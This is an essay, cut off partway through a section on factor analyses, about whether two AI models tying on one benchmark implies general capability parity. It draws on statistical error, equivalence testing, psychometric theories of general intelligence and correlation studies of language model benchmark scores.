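# Whether parity on one benchmark implies parity in general capability between AI models

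## What a benchmark tie is, and what it is taken to show

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, roughly matched American models that were two months older on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. But it was about eight months behind the leading models on the tests that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran in April 2026.

The two findings need not conflict, because the tests were different. But a reader who had seen only the first set of results could easily have formed a view of the model as a whole. People regularly infer that two models are about equally good because they got the same score, often without noticing that they are making an inference. The inference is sometimes sound, and defining a tie precisely helps show when.

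### Benchmarks, scores and correlations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a task, a metric that grades the work, and a "phenomenon" that the two together stand for. In GSM8K, the task is to solve grade-school math word problems, the metric counts answers that exactly match the correct one, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers. Evaluators cannot count reasoning directly, so they infer it from this percentage. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the extent to which the score supports that inference.

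A narrow benchmark covers one domain, such as competition mathematics or bug fixing. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and when people compare AI companies or countries, they are mostly comparing these models.

Much of the evidence about what a score on a narrow test reveals about other abilities consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities move together across a group. If the models that do better at mathematics also tend to do better at coding, the correlation between the two scores is positive. At 1, the scores plotted against each other would lie exactly on a rising straight line, and at 0 they would have no straight-line relation. Scores on different tests do tend to rise together across language models, so a tie in mathematics might be evidence about other abilities. But a correlation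 describes the group as a whole, and unless it is perfect, two models that tie in mathematics can still differ on other tests.

### How close a tie is

Take a benchmark of 200 questions on which two models both score 90%. Its makers could have written 200 other questions of the same kind, and the scores would then have come out slightly different. The standard error measures the typical size of that wobble. For questions with only right and wrong answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

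SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ),

where s is the score and n the number of questions. Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021, or about 2 points. The gap between two independent scores carries the error of both, and errors add as squares: √(2.1² + 2.1²) is about 3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so for this tie it runs from about −6 to +6. The models got the same score, and either of them could still be 6 points better. Near the top of the scale that is a lot. A model that is right 93% of the time makes 7 mistakes in a hundred questions; one that is right 87% of the time makes 13.

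These figures are realistic, since GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is about this size. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 91.4% on it and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, each with a standard error of 2.0 points. The same arithmetic gives an interval of about −5 to +6 points for the half-point gap.

Evaluators can measure the difference between two models more precisely by giving both the same questions and comparing their results question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so some of the noise in their scores cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs this way and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is about as large as that of one score. In the example, this reduces the gap a tie could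 hide from 6 points to about 4.

A second source of noise is the model itself, which may answer the same question differently on another try. Wang finds that this noise is usually the larger part of what remains after pairing. Averaging over many tries removes most of it. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to count as significantly different under the crude method. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

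More questions help too. Miller estimates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 of them to detect a true 3-point gap four times out of five. But the calculation cuts the variance of the difference between two models by a third, when a correlation of 0.5 between them should halve it. Corrected, the stated assumptions give about 730 questions, still far above 200.

A claim of parity also depends on which questions it covers. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards institute that houses CAISI, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Inferring an ability from a tie requires the second kind of accuracy, which is harder to estimate precisely. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider population.

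### No significant difference, and shown to be equivalent

An interval from −6 to +6 contains zero, so a statistician would report no significant difference between the two models. Concluding from this that there is no difference is an old mistake, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, count among the most widespread in the scientific literature. A ten-question quiz would show no significant difference between most pairs of frontier models because it is too short to detect real differences.

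Showing that two models are equivalent takes a different test. The analyst first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference to be ignored, then tests whether the true gap could be at least that large in either model's favour, and claims equivalence only if the data reject both possibilities. In practice, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies wholly inside the margin. For the two models that both score 90%, that interval is about ±4.9 points with independent scores and ±3.5 with paired ones. An exact tie on 200 questions can therefore support a claim that the models are equal to within 5 points, but not to within 2.

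Benchmark parity means that two models' scores differ by less than a stated margin after allowing for sampling error. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a standard primer, points out that a study can also find neither a significant difference nor equivalence. Lakens calls that outcome undetermined, and the 200-question tie is an example at a 2-point margin.

The margin has to be chosen according to how the result will be used. Drug regulators accept a generic as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for its ratio to the original falls between 0.80 and 1.25. For AI models, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points to compare eight models at the top of its scale, because the next group is 30 to 48 points lower. That margin is sensible for picking a tier but would be far too loose for ranking the eight models. Halving the margin quadruples the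 number of questions needed.

Few people who announce a tie test for equivalence. Developers often compress a model so that it runs more cheaply, then report that the small version is as good as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 such claims and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. In one of Singh's own experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 GSM8K problems. On nearly 18% of the problems, one version was right and the other wrong, and these were split almost evenly between the two. Singh calculates that certifying this pair as equivalent within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. Even that looks low, because Lakens's formula, which allows for the chance of failing either of the two tests that equivalence requires, gives nearly 3,800. Bean and colleagues found that only 16%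 of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Ties at the ceiling

A tie is weak evidence of equal ability when the test is too easy for both models, however many questions it has. If both models can answer every question, both will score close to 100%, losing marks only through slips or errors in the answer key, even if one is far better at harder questions. A good school pupil and a professor of mathematics would tie on a times-table test for the same reason. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers five models on three sets of competition mathematics problems, and every score is between 95% and 100%. On one of those sets, which has 58 problems, the best and worst models differ by about two problems.

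Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the point where a benchmark no longer reliably separates the top models and their scores approach its observed ceiling. If the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, they call this stagnation. For example, five models might all score 40% because the test is noisy or faulty, or because they share a weakness that a later model will overcome.

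Akhtar and colleagues' index rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as having high or very high saturation, but that count depends heavily on how the index treats test size. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap. By default, it treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so 200 questions count as about 14. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed.

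A tie at the ceiling can be genuine. If the test validly measures a well-defined skill, both models may have mastered it, as Akhtar and colleagues note, and they are equally good for a user who needs that skill and nothing harder. The tie does not show how the models compare on harder work in the same subject.

### What "equally capable" can mean

General parity, the conclusion drawn from a benchmark tie, is even vaguer than the tie itself. In its loosest sense, it means having the same score on a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. CAISI's index gives equal weight to five domains: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In any such index, strengths can offset weaknesses. A model that scores 90% in mathematics and 50% in coding has the same average as a model with those scores reversed, but the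 two would not be equally useful as coding assistants.

A stricter reading requires the same profile, meaning that two models score about the same in every domain on a wide, stated list, and not only on average. This is closest to what "general capability parity" ought to mean.

The strictest form of parity is equal success on every task that matters for a particular decision. Matching profiles of domain scores do not guarantee it, because each domain score is an average. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline, and in 145 of them the two had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of those 145, they still got different questions right. If a model and its compressed copy can tie while getting different questions right, there is little reason to expect a closer match between tied models from rival labs.

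All of these readings concern what models can do now. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI tests need an explicit theory of capability, mentions another idea of general intelligence, the ability to accumulate and recombine skills. Two models might tie on every existing test and still differ in this ability.

### From the tie to the conclusion

Written out, the argument from a tie to general parity has four premises:

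1. The two models tie on the test.
2. The score reflects the skill, and not preparation for the test.
3. The skill tracks general capability.
4. It does so equally for both models.

The first premise is a matter for the statistics above: enough questions, paired answers and a stated margin.

The second fails most obviously when a developer has trained a model on the test's questions or on close copies of them. Evidence about it comes from held-out tests, whose questions developers have never had, from altered versions of familiar questions, and from experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model for one test and track its scores on others. It can also fail because of how a test is run or scored. Singh changed only the rule that picks the final answer out of a model's output, and the score on GSM8K rose from 23% to 57%. CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without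 a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. If each lab reports its own model's score under the settings it prefers, a tie may depend heavily on those settings.

Correlations across many models bear on the third premise, and so do comparisons between test scores and real work. Some objections to benchmarks count against this premise, while others support it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of these objections, reports the charge that presenting a test as general-purpose is "dangerous and deceptive", since no fixed set of questions covers everything. It also reports the complaint that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so a lab can pass off ordinary progress as progress in safety. The second complaint supports the third premise, at least for the tests it covers, because it suggests that a score on a seemingly specific test may carry a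 lot of information about general capability.

The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. If models scoring 90% in mathematics average 100 on some capability index, with individual models scattered from 85 to 115, the correlation could be strong and two models that tie at 90% could still be 30 points apart on the index. One lab may have put most of its effort into mathematics, so that its model is stronger there than in other domains. The second premise still holds, because the mathematical skill is real, but the score overstates the model's other abilities. Only the two models' results in other domains can show whether they are equally capable overall, and an evaluator who has those results hardly needs the tie.

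In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that good evidence for each premise is not enough to support the whole argument, because one study's conclusion may not be the next study's starting point. For example, one study might establish that olympiad scores are free of contamination, and another that "mathematics" correlated with everything else among the models of 2024. If the second study measured mathematics with school word problems, on models two generations old, we would still need evidence that its result applies to olympiad scores and current models. Reynolds also cites the measurement theorist Michael Kane's point that strength in one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. Even a carefully measured tie on thousands of fresh questions is evidence for only the first two premises.

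## Why test scores rise together, and how much one tie reveals

The third premise, that one skill tracks general capability, is much older than language models. Psychologists have argued over the human version since 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. They mostly agree that these correlations exist but still disagree about their cause. We can work out how much a tie reveals from the size of the correlations alone, but their cause matters when we apply a correlation found in one group of models to a model built differently.

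### Spearman's schoolboys

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared boys' places in classics, French, English and mathematics at a preparatory school, after adjusting for age. He also had a ranking of their musical ability, and he tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. For the 22 boys who took music lessons, all fifteen correlations were positive:

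| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

The numbers fall or hold steady along each row and down each column, with one exception. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. He inferred that all the subjects draw on "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", some more heavily than others, and that anything else a subject requires is specific to that subject. He left open what the function was in psychological terms.

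Spearman pointed out that a correlation measures a tendency and so implies exceptions. The best musician in the school, for example, was far from the top academically.

The sample of 22 boys was small, but later psychologists found positive correlations between mental tests in one population after another, a pattern they named the positive manifold. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50 before looking for the same pattern in AI. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain a table of correlations. In human data, the largest dimension usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores, and psychologists call it the general factor, or g.

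### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea fits into one line of algebra. First put every test on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. A test-taker's score on test i is then

x_i = λ_i g + e_i.

Here g is the test-taker's level on the general factor, also with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading λ_i measures how strongly the test score varies with g. The remainder e_i is everything else that affects the score, including luck and special talent for this test. The model assumes that the remainders are unrelated to g or to one another.

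On this scale, the correlation between two tests is the average of the product of their scores. Multiplying out gives

x₁x₂ = λ₁λ₂g² + λ₁ge₂ + λ₂ge₁ + e₁e₂.

The average of g² is 1, and the other three terms average zero because their parts are unrelated. That leaves r = λ₁λ₂, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72.

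Spearman's own table allows a rough check of the model. The three correlations among classics, French and English imply loadings of 0.98, 0.84 and 0.79, and the correlation between music and classics then implies a loading of 0.64 for music. The model therefore predicts that music correlates 0.54 with French and 0.51 with English. Spearman observed 0.57 and 0.51. The fit is worse for mathematics, where the model predicts a correlation of 0.60 with French and Spearman observed 0.67.

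### Thomson's dice

A good fit does not show that a general ability exists. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point with dice in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916). Suppose each of two test scores is the total of several dice, and some of the dice count towards both. Thomson showed that the correlation between the scores is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each test. Two tests with 20 and 21 dice that share five of them correlate at 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24.

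Thomson designed ten imaginary tests out of 145 dice. Most of the dice counted towards only one test, 36 counted towards several, and none counted towards more than five. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys, and he applied Spearman's own check for a general factor to the results. A perfect hierarchy scores 1, and the dice averaged 1.04. In his published comments, Spearman brought up prearranged cards and coins. Thomson granted that he had chosen the overlaps on purpose, but argued that Spearman's check could not distinguish such an arrangement from a general factor, so passing it did not prove that either was present.

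A smaller example, without dice, uses four independent mental processes, such as memory, vocabulary, calculation and visualisation, which vary equally from person to person. Each of four tests adds up three of the processes and leaves out a different one. Any two tests then share two processes, so Thomson's formula gives a correlation of 2/√(3 × 3) = 0.67 for every pair. No process enters all four tests, yet a one-factor model in which every test has a loading of 0.82 gives the same correlations, because 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67. If the processes follow bell curves, the two accounts predict exactly the same distribution of scores across the four tests, so testing more people would not tell them apart.

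Thomson had shown only that the correlations left open whether general ability exists, and he warned readers not to conclude that it was a fiction. In later work he went further and argued that the mind consists of many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test samples some of them. If one test samples a share p₁ of all the bonds and another samples a share p₂, the two will on average correlate at √(p₁p₂).

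Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that this is Spearman's formula under another name, since √p₁ and √p₂ play the same role as the loadings. Tredoux considers a bond that can help with any test to be a small piece of general ability already. The objection is good against the later theory, in which any bond may turn up in any test, but weaker against the four-process example, where each process is useless for one of the tests.

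Some evidence from people also fits badly with sampling theory. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three problems that other psychologists had raised. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings, although they ought to sample few bonds. Second, scanning a picture and scanning one's memory seem unrelated but correlate strongly, whereas repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the theory predicts a general decline.

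### Several abilities, or abilities that help each other

The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone accepted that it was reasonable to postulate a common factor, since all intelligence tests correlate positively, but he denied that one factor was enough. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), he developed a method that allows any number of factors, with Spearman's single-factor model as a special case. He applied it to twenty tests that another psychologist had used to defend the single factor, and found that they required two factors and fell into a verbal group and a perceptual group.

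Thurstone also noticed that the general factor depends on the choice of tests. One can easily assemble several sets of tests that each fit a one-factor model, but a mix of tests from different sets usually does not fit one. He argued that choosing one of the original factors as the general one is therefore statistically arbitrary. The same would hold for AI, where a factor extracted mostly from coding benchmarks will lean towards coding.

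In people, the choice of tests has turned out to matter less than it might have. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a study in which general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95. Those sets were broad, however, so the finding gives little reason to expect the same of tests that cover one domain.

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make better use of memory. They call this mutualism and borrow the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

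dx_i/dt = a_i x_i(1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_{j≠i} M_ij x_j x_i/K_i.

The left side is how fast ability i grows. In the first term on the right, the ability grows at a rate set by a_i and levels off at a limit, K_i. The second term adds the boost from all the other abilities, where M_ij is how strongly ability j boosts ability i.

In their main simulation, van der Maas and colleagues gave 1,000 simulated people 16 abilities each, drew every limit independently and set every M_ij to 0.05. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus 5% of the combined level of the other fifteen. Solving these equations gives a final level on ability i proportional to K_i + 0.2(K₁ + … + K₁₆). The sum in brackets is the same for all of a person's abilities, so a high sum raises them all. The resulting correlation between abilities is 0.51, consistent with the roughly 0.5 in the simulation. Without mutual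 help, the correlations were close to zero.

The team also simulated the traditional explanation by removing the mutual help and drawing each person's limits from a correlated distribution. The correlations were again about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted both sets of data.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, revives Thomson's idea and specifies the processes involved. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021), Conway, Kovacs and colleagues describe executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, that many kinds of test items require. Other processes are used in only one domain, such as verbal or spatial tasks, and no single process is needed for every item.

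Under the theory, the chance of solving an item is the product of the chances of meeting each kind of demand, so strength in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another, as it could if abilities were simply added. Someone who meets the executive demands of a spatial puzzle with probability 0.9 and the spatial demands with probability 0.8 solves it 72% of the time. If the first probability drops to 0.5, even perfect spatial ability cannot lift the success rate above 50%. Weak executive processes therefore limit performance on many tests at once, which makes scores on those tests rise and fall together.

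*Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a critical reply to Kovacs and Conway's theory, questions whether processes inferred from mental tests correspond to anything in the brain and whether they can explain much. As a compromise, it suggests that g may be a sum of many separate biological influences but is probably still a real trait at the psychological level, one that test scores reflect.

### A summary or a cause

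The term "general factor", or g, is used in two senses. As a statistical summary, g is a number computed from test scores, and hardly anyone disputes that it can be computed. As a cause, g would be a property of the test-taker, such as mental speed, that makes all the scores high or low. A cost-of-living index is a summary in the first sense, because it tracks thousands of prices and is useful for comparing years but doesn't cause any of those prices to rise.

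Kovacs and Conway (2019) also read IQ as an index of specific abilities. In a conference abstract, they report that data simulated from their theory, which includes no general ability, still fit a model with a general factor at the top. Finding that factor in real data therefore does not show whether it causes anything, since data with a true common cause would look the same.

If mathematics and coding scores have gone together in a hundred similar models, they will probably go together in the next one, whether the correlation reflects a single cause or only summarizes the scores. The explanations lead to different predictions when a developer does something new. Suppose a lab finds a way to raise mathematics scores sharply. If it strengthened a single cause of all performance, coding should improve too. If it improved a process that only mathematics tests use, coding will stay where it was,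 and anyone who relies on the old correlation will overestimate the model's coding ability. Under mutualism, the outcome would depend on whether mathematics helps coding while the model is still learning. Correlations measured at one time cannot show which explanation is right, but experiments that change one ability and track the others can.

### What a tie on one test reveals

Suppose two models tie in mathematics and an evaluator wants to know how far apart they might be in coding. The calculation below assumes that scores on the two tests follow a joint normal distribution, which means that scores on each test form a bell curve, the relation between them is a straight line, and the scatter around that line is the same at every level. It also assumes that the two models are random draws from the group and that the evaluator knows nothing else about them.

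With both tests on the standard scale, a model's coding score y can be split into a part that its mathematics score x predicts and a part d that it does not:

y = rx + d.

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 1 for y and r² for rx. That leaves 1 − r² for d. Subtracting model B's equation from model A's gives the gap in coding:

y_A − y_B = r(x_A − x_B) + (d_A − d_B).

When the models tie in mathematics, the first term on the right is zero. The variance of the coding gap is 2 for two models picked at random, one unit from each model, and 2(1 − r²) for two models that tie in mathematics. The standard deviation of the gap for tied models is therefore √(1 − r²) times that for random pairs.

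Krakauer reports an average correlation between benchmarks of 0.73 among seven language models from mid-2024 and 0.43 among four later ones. Krakauer also reports 0.96 for the most closely related benchmarks over a longer period. These groups of models are too small to estimate a correlation precisely, so the values are only examples. The last two columns of the table assume that coding scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across all models.

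| Correlation between the tests | Spread of gaps left after a tie | 95% of gaps lie within | Chance of a gap above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | ±28 points | 48% |
| 0.43 | 90% | ±25 points | 43% |
| 0.73 | 68% | ±19 points | 30% |
| 0.96 | 28% | ±8 points | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.43, the tie is almost no evidence about coding. At 0.73, which most people would call a strong correlation, it removes only about a third of the spread in coding scores, and almost one tied pair in three still differs by more than 10 points. Halving the spread takes a correlation of 0.87. Correlations are usually described by the share of variance they account for, which is 53% at 0.73 (0.73² = 0.53). That figure makes the tie seem more informative than it is, because variance is measured in squared points, while the gap between two models is measured in points.

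Thurstone pictured tests as arrows, with the correlation between two perfectly reliable tests equal to the cosine of the angle between them. Among models that tie on one test, the spread of scores on the other, as a fraction of its full spread, is the sine of that angle. A correlation of 0.73 corresponds to 43 degrees, almost halfway to the right angle that represents no correlation.

The formula should use the correlation between scores as measured, including their noise. Researchers sometimes report a corrected figure, which estimates the correlation without measurement error. Spearman invented such a correction. At the village school he also studied, single rankings of children's intelligence and of their sensory discrimination correlated at 0.38 on average. After correction, the estimated correlation between the two underlying abilities was about 1. A tie on one of his actual rankings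 would have left 92% of the spread on another, while the corrected figure would suggest that it left none.

The normality assumption fails for ties near a benchmark's ceiling. Models with scores near the ceiling vary more on other tests than models with middling scores, so the formula overstates how much such a tie reveals.

### When all the models are good

Frontier models are much more alike than language models in general, which weakens the correlations between their benchmark scores. This effect is called range restriction. Spearman used it in 1904 to help explain a result that seemed to refute him, an average correlation of just 0.06 between Columbia University students' mental test scores and their course grades. He argued that universities select able students, who differ less from one another than schoolchildren do, so their correlations are bound to be lower. But he mainly blamed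 the rushed testing, since the researchers had put students through 22 tests in 45 minutes, three at a time.

The size of the effect follows from the equation y = rx + d. Suppose that in the narrower group the mathematics scores have only a fraction u of their full standard deviation, while the scatter d stays the same. The predictable part of the coding score now has a variance of r²u² instead of r², and the correlation becomes

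r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.73 and u = 0.3, this is 0.219/0.718, or about 0.31. The formula assumes that the group is narrow because of its mathematics scores. If the group is instead narrow in the general factor, and both tests load equally on that factor, a correlation of 0.73 drops further, to about 0.20.

Tied frontier models are no further apart in coding than other tied models, even though the correlation is lower among frontier models. The scatter d is the same, so 95% of the coding gaps still lie within ±19 points. But the evaluator learns less from the tie, because two frontier models picked without looking at their mathematics scores already lie within about ±20 points of each other in coding. The tie narrows that range by only about 5%, so it adds little to what the evaluator already knew from both being frontier models.

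An evaluator therefore needs to know which models a correlation was measured on. A correlation of 0.73 across models ranging from small hobby models to the frontier implies a much weaker one among the top ten. If the 0.73 had been measured among only the top ten, an evaluator could use it without reducing it.

### Why more tests help

A tie on several tests is better evidence than a tie on one, because the remainders partly cancel. Suppose that k tests have equal loadings, so that any two of them correlate at r = λ². Their average contains the general factor at full strength, but the variance of the combined remainder falls from 1 − r to (1 − r)/k. The squared correlation between the average and the general factor is then

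R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. After a tie on the average, the spread of gaps in the general factor shrinks to √(1 − R) of its original size. With r = 0.73, a tie on one test leaves 52% of that spread, and a tie on the average of five tests leaves 26%. With r = 0.43, 75% remains after one test and 46% after five, so a tie on five tests with r = 0.43 is only slightly more informative than a tie on one test with r = 0.73.

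In Spearman's own data, pooling three rankings of the village children's intelligence and three of their sensory discrimination raised the correlation between the two from 0.38 to 0.66. The same reasoning about cancelling remainders predicts 0.64.

Two models that are equal on the general factor can still differ on particular skills. If a sixth test has the same loading as the other five, again with r = 0.73, a tie on one of the five leaves 68% of the spread of gaps on the sixth, and a tie on the average of all five leaves 57%. Even a tie on the average of infinitely many such tests would leave 52%, because part of the score on the sixth test is specific to that test and can't be predicted from the others.

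The tests also have to differ from one another. If five mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.9 among themselves and at 0.73 with a coding benchmark, a tie on one of them leaves 68% of the spread in coding scores, and a tie on the average of all five leaves 65%. The four extra benchmarks measure mathematical skill more precisely but add almost no information about coding. If they had come from four other domains, and all the correlations were 0.73, a tie on the average would have left 57%.

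### From the group to a single model

Correlations between test scores come from differences between the members of a group. An ability that all of them have to the same degree doesn't affect the correlations, however much the tests depend on it. If everyone in the four-process example had equally good memory, memory would contribute nothing to the correlations, yet a person who lost it would do badly on three of the four tests.

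Members with the same level on the general factor can also reach it in different ways. Suppose Anna scores 9 for memory, 3 for vocabulary, 6 for calculation and 6 for visualisation, while Ben scores 6 for each. Both total 18 on the test that omits visualisation and on the test that omits calculation. They also have the same average over all four tests, and a one-factor analysis would place them at the same level. But Anna beats Ben 21 to 18 on the test without vocabulary and loses 15 to 18 on the test without memory. In the mutualism simulations, too, one person may do well because of an exceptional memory and another because of a gift for language, although the population fits a single factor.

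*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes a lasting division in psychology between research on how minds in general work and research on the dimensions along which people differ. A general factor belongs to the second kind of research. It may match a mechanism inside each member of the group, but showing this requires separate evidence about the mechanism.

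Knowledge about a particular model can turn a tie into evidence of a difference. The calculation above treated the two models as random draws, so the expected gap in coding was zero. Suppose we know that one lab gave its model extra mathematics training, which raised its mathematics score by 5 points and did nothing for coding. Both tests have a standard deviation of 10 points and correlate at 0.73. If the two models tie in mathematics, the specially trained one would have been 5 points behind without the extra training. A model that far behind in mathematics is on average 0.73 × 5, or nearly 4, points behind in coding, so the best guess is that the specially trained model is the weaker coder.

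## Correlations and factor analyses of language model scores

Researchers have measured how strongly language models' scores on different tests correlate, in samples of a handful to several thousand models. Nearly all find positive correlations and one large dimension. They disagree mainly about how many smaller dimensions there are.

### Components, factors and chance

The first component in principal component analysis (PCA) is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. Each later component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as tests. When scores are standardized, each test has a variance of 1, so twelve tests have a total variance of 12, and a component with a variance of 9 accounts for 75% of it.

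The share of variance explained by the first principal component depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they correlate. If k tests all correlate at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. At r = 0.73, this is 80% for four tests and 75% for twelve. Four uncorrelated tests would still give 25%, and usually more in a small sample, because PCA also captures chance correlations.

Factor analysis separates out the variance specific to each test, as in Spearman's model, and extracts factors only from the variance the tests share. PCA includes the test-specific variance, so its first component usually accounts for a somewhat larger share of the variance than the first factor does.

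Parallel analysis helps analysts decide how many dimensions to keep. They make many random tables the same size as the real one, for instance by shuffling each test's scores among the models, and analyse them in the same way. They keep a dimension only if it is larger than the matching dimension in 95% of the random tables.

### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, most of them from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks from the public test suite HELM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using a method that balances fit against simplicity, they identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict the next word of a text). The three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The factor model fitted poorly, as they had expected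 with so few language models, but a second, Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, grouped the tasks in much the same way.

The reasoning factor correlated at 0.51 with comprehension but at only 0.22 with language modelling. One reason may be instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50).

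Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 language models and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, well above the usual figure for people. They expected four distinct abilities beneath a general factor, but a factor model with that structure produced no usable solution. The factor model they settled on has a general factor that accounts for 66% of the variance and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

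The choice of tests probably made the general factor look stronger. Nine of the 12 tests consisted of questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects in multiple-choice form. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Oddly, the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics test.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence. Gignac had argued elsewhere that a test of intelligence needs novel problems, and that language models, because of how developers train them, may show achievement (acquired expertise) instead. The paper cites IBM's Watson, which beat two Jeopardy! champions in 2011 but was built to answer that quiz show's questions. None of the 12 tests measured reasoning about unfamiliar problems well, so Ilić and Gignac left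 open whether their factor reflected intelligence or achievement.

### One factor, with exceptions

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, reanalysed two versions of Hugging Face's public leaderboard, an older one with 3,792 models and a newer one with 1,543, each with six benchmarks. In both, every benchmark had a clearly positive loading on a single factor. But on the older leaderboard, the one-factor model failed a standard check, with an error index of 0.30, where anything above 0.08 counts as poor.

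When Federiakin allowed two pairs of tests to be related in ways the general factor does not explain, the fit improved but was still not acceptable on that index. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K were more closely related than the factor predicts, probably because MMLU includes some mathematics. Among models with the same general ability, those that did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions (the correlation was −0.56).

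One factor fits the newer leaderboard better, but the tests' loadings on it vary widely. In the final model, after a correction for guessing, the loading is 0.97 for a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks, 0.60 for instruction following and 0.57 for competition mathematics. Multiplying the last two gives a predicted correlation of 0.34 between mathematics and instruction following. Models tied in mathematics would therefore still show 94% of the full spread in instruction-following scores, even though both tests load on the same general factor.

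In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the leaderboard. They compared six possible structures by how well each predicted answers it had not been fitted to. Their main measure was the chance that a structure rates a correct answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one. A single general factor reached 90%, and a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark reached 95%. Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, with no general factor, also reached 95%, with only a slightly larger average error. If we know how a model does on a benchmark, also knowing its general ability adds little to a prediction of its other answers on that benchmark.

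### How much a tie leaves open in practice

The Hugging Face samples consist largely of small models that enthusiasts have modified. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) instead used scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests widely used models from many developers. Their data covered 156 models and ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

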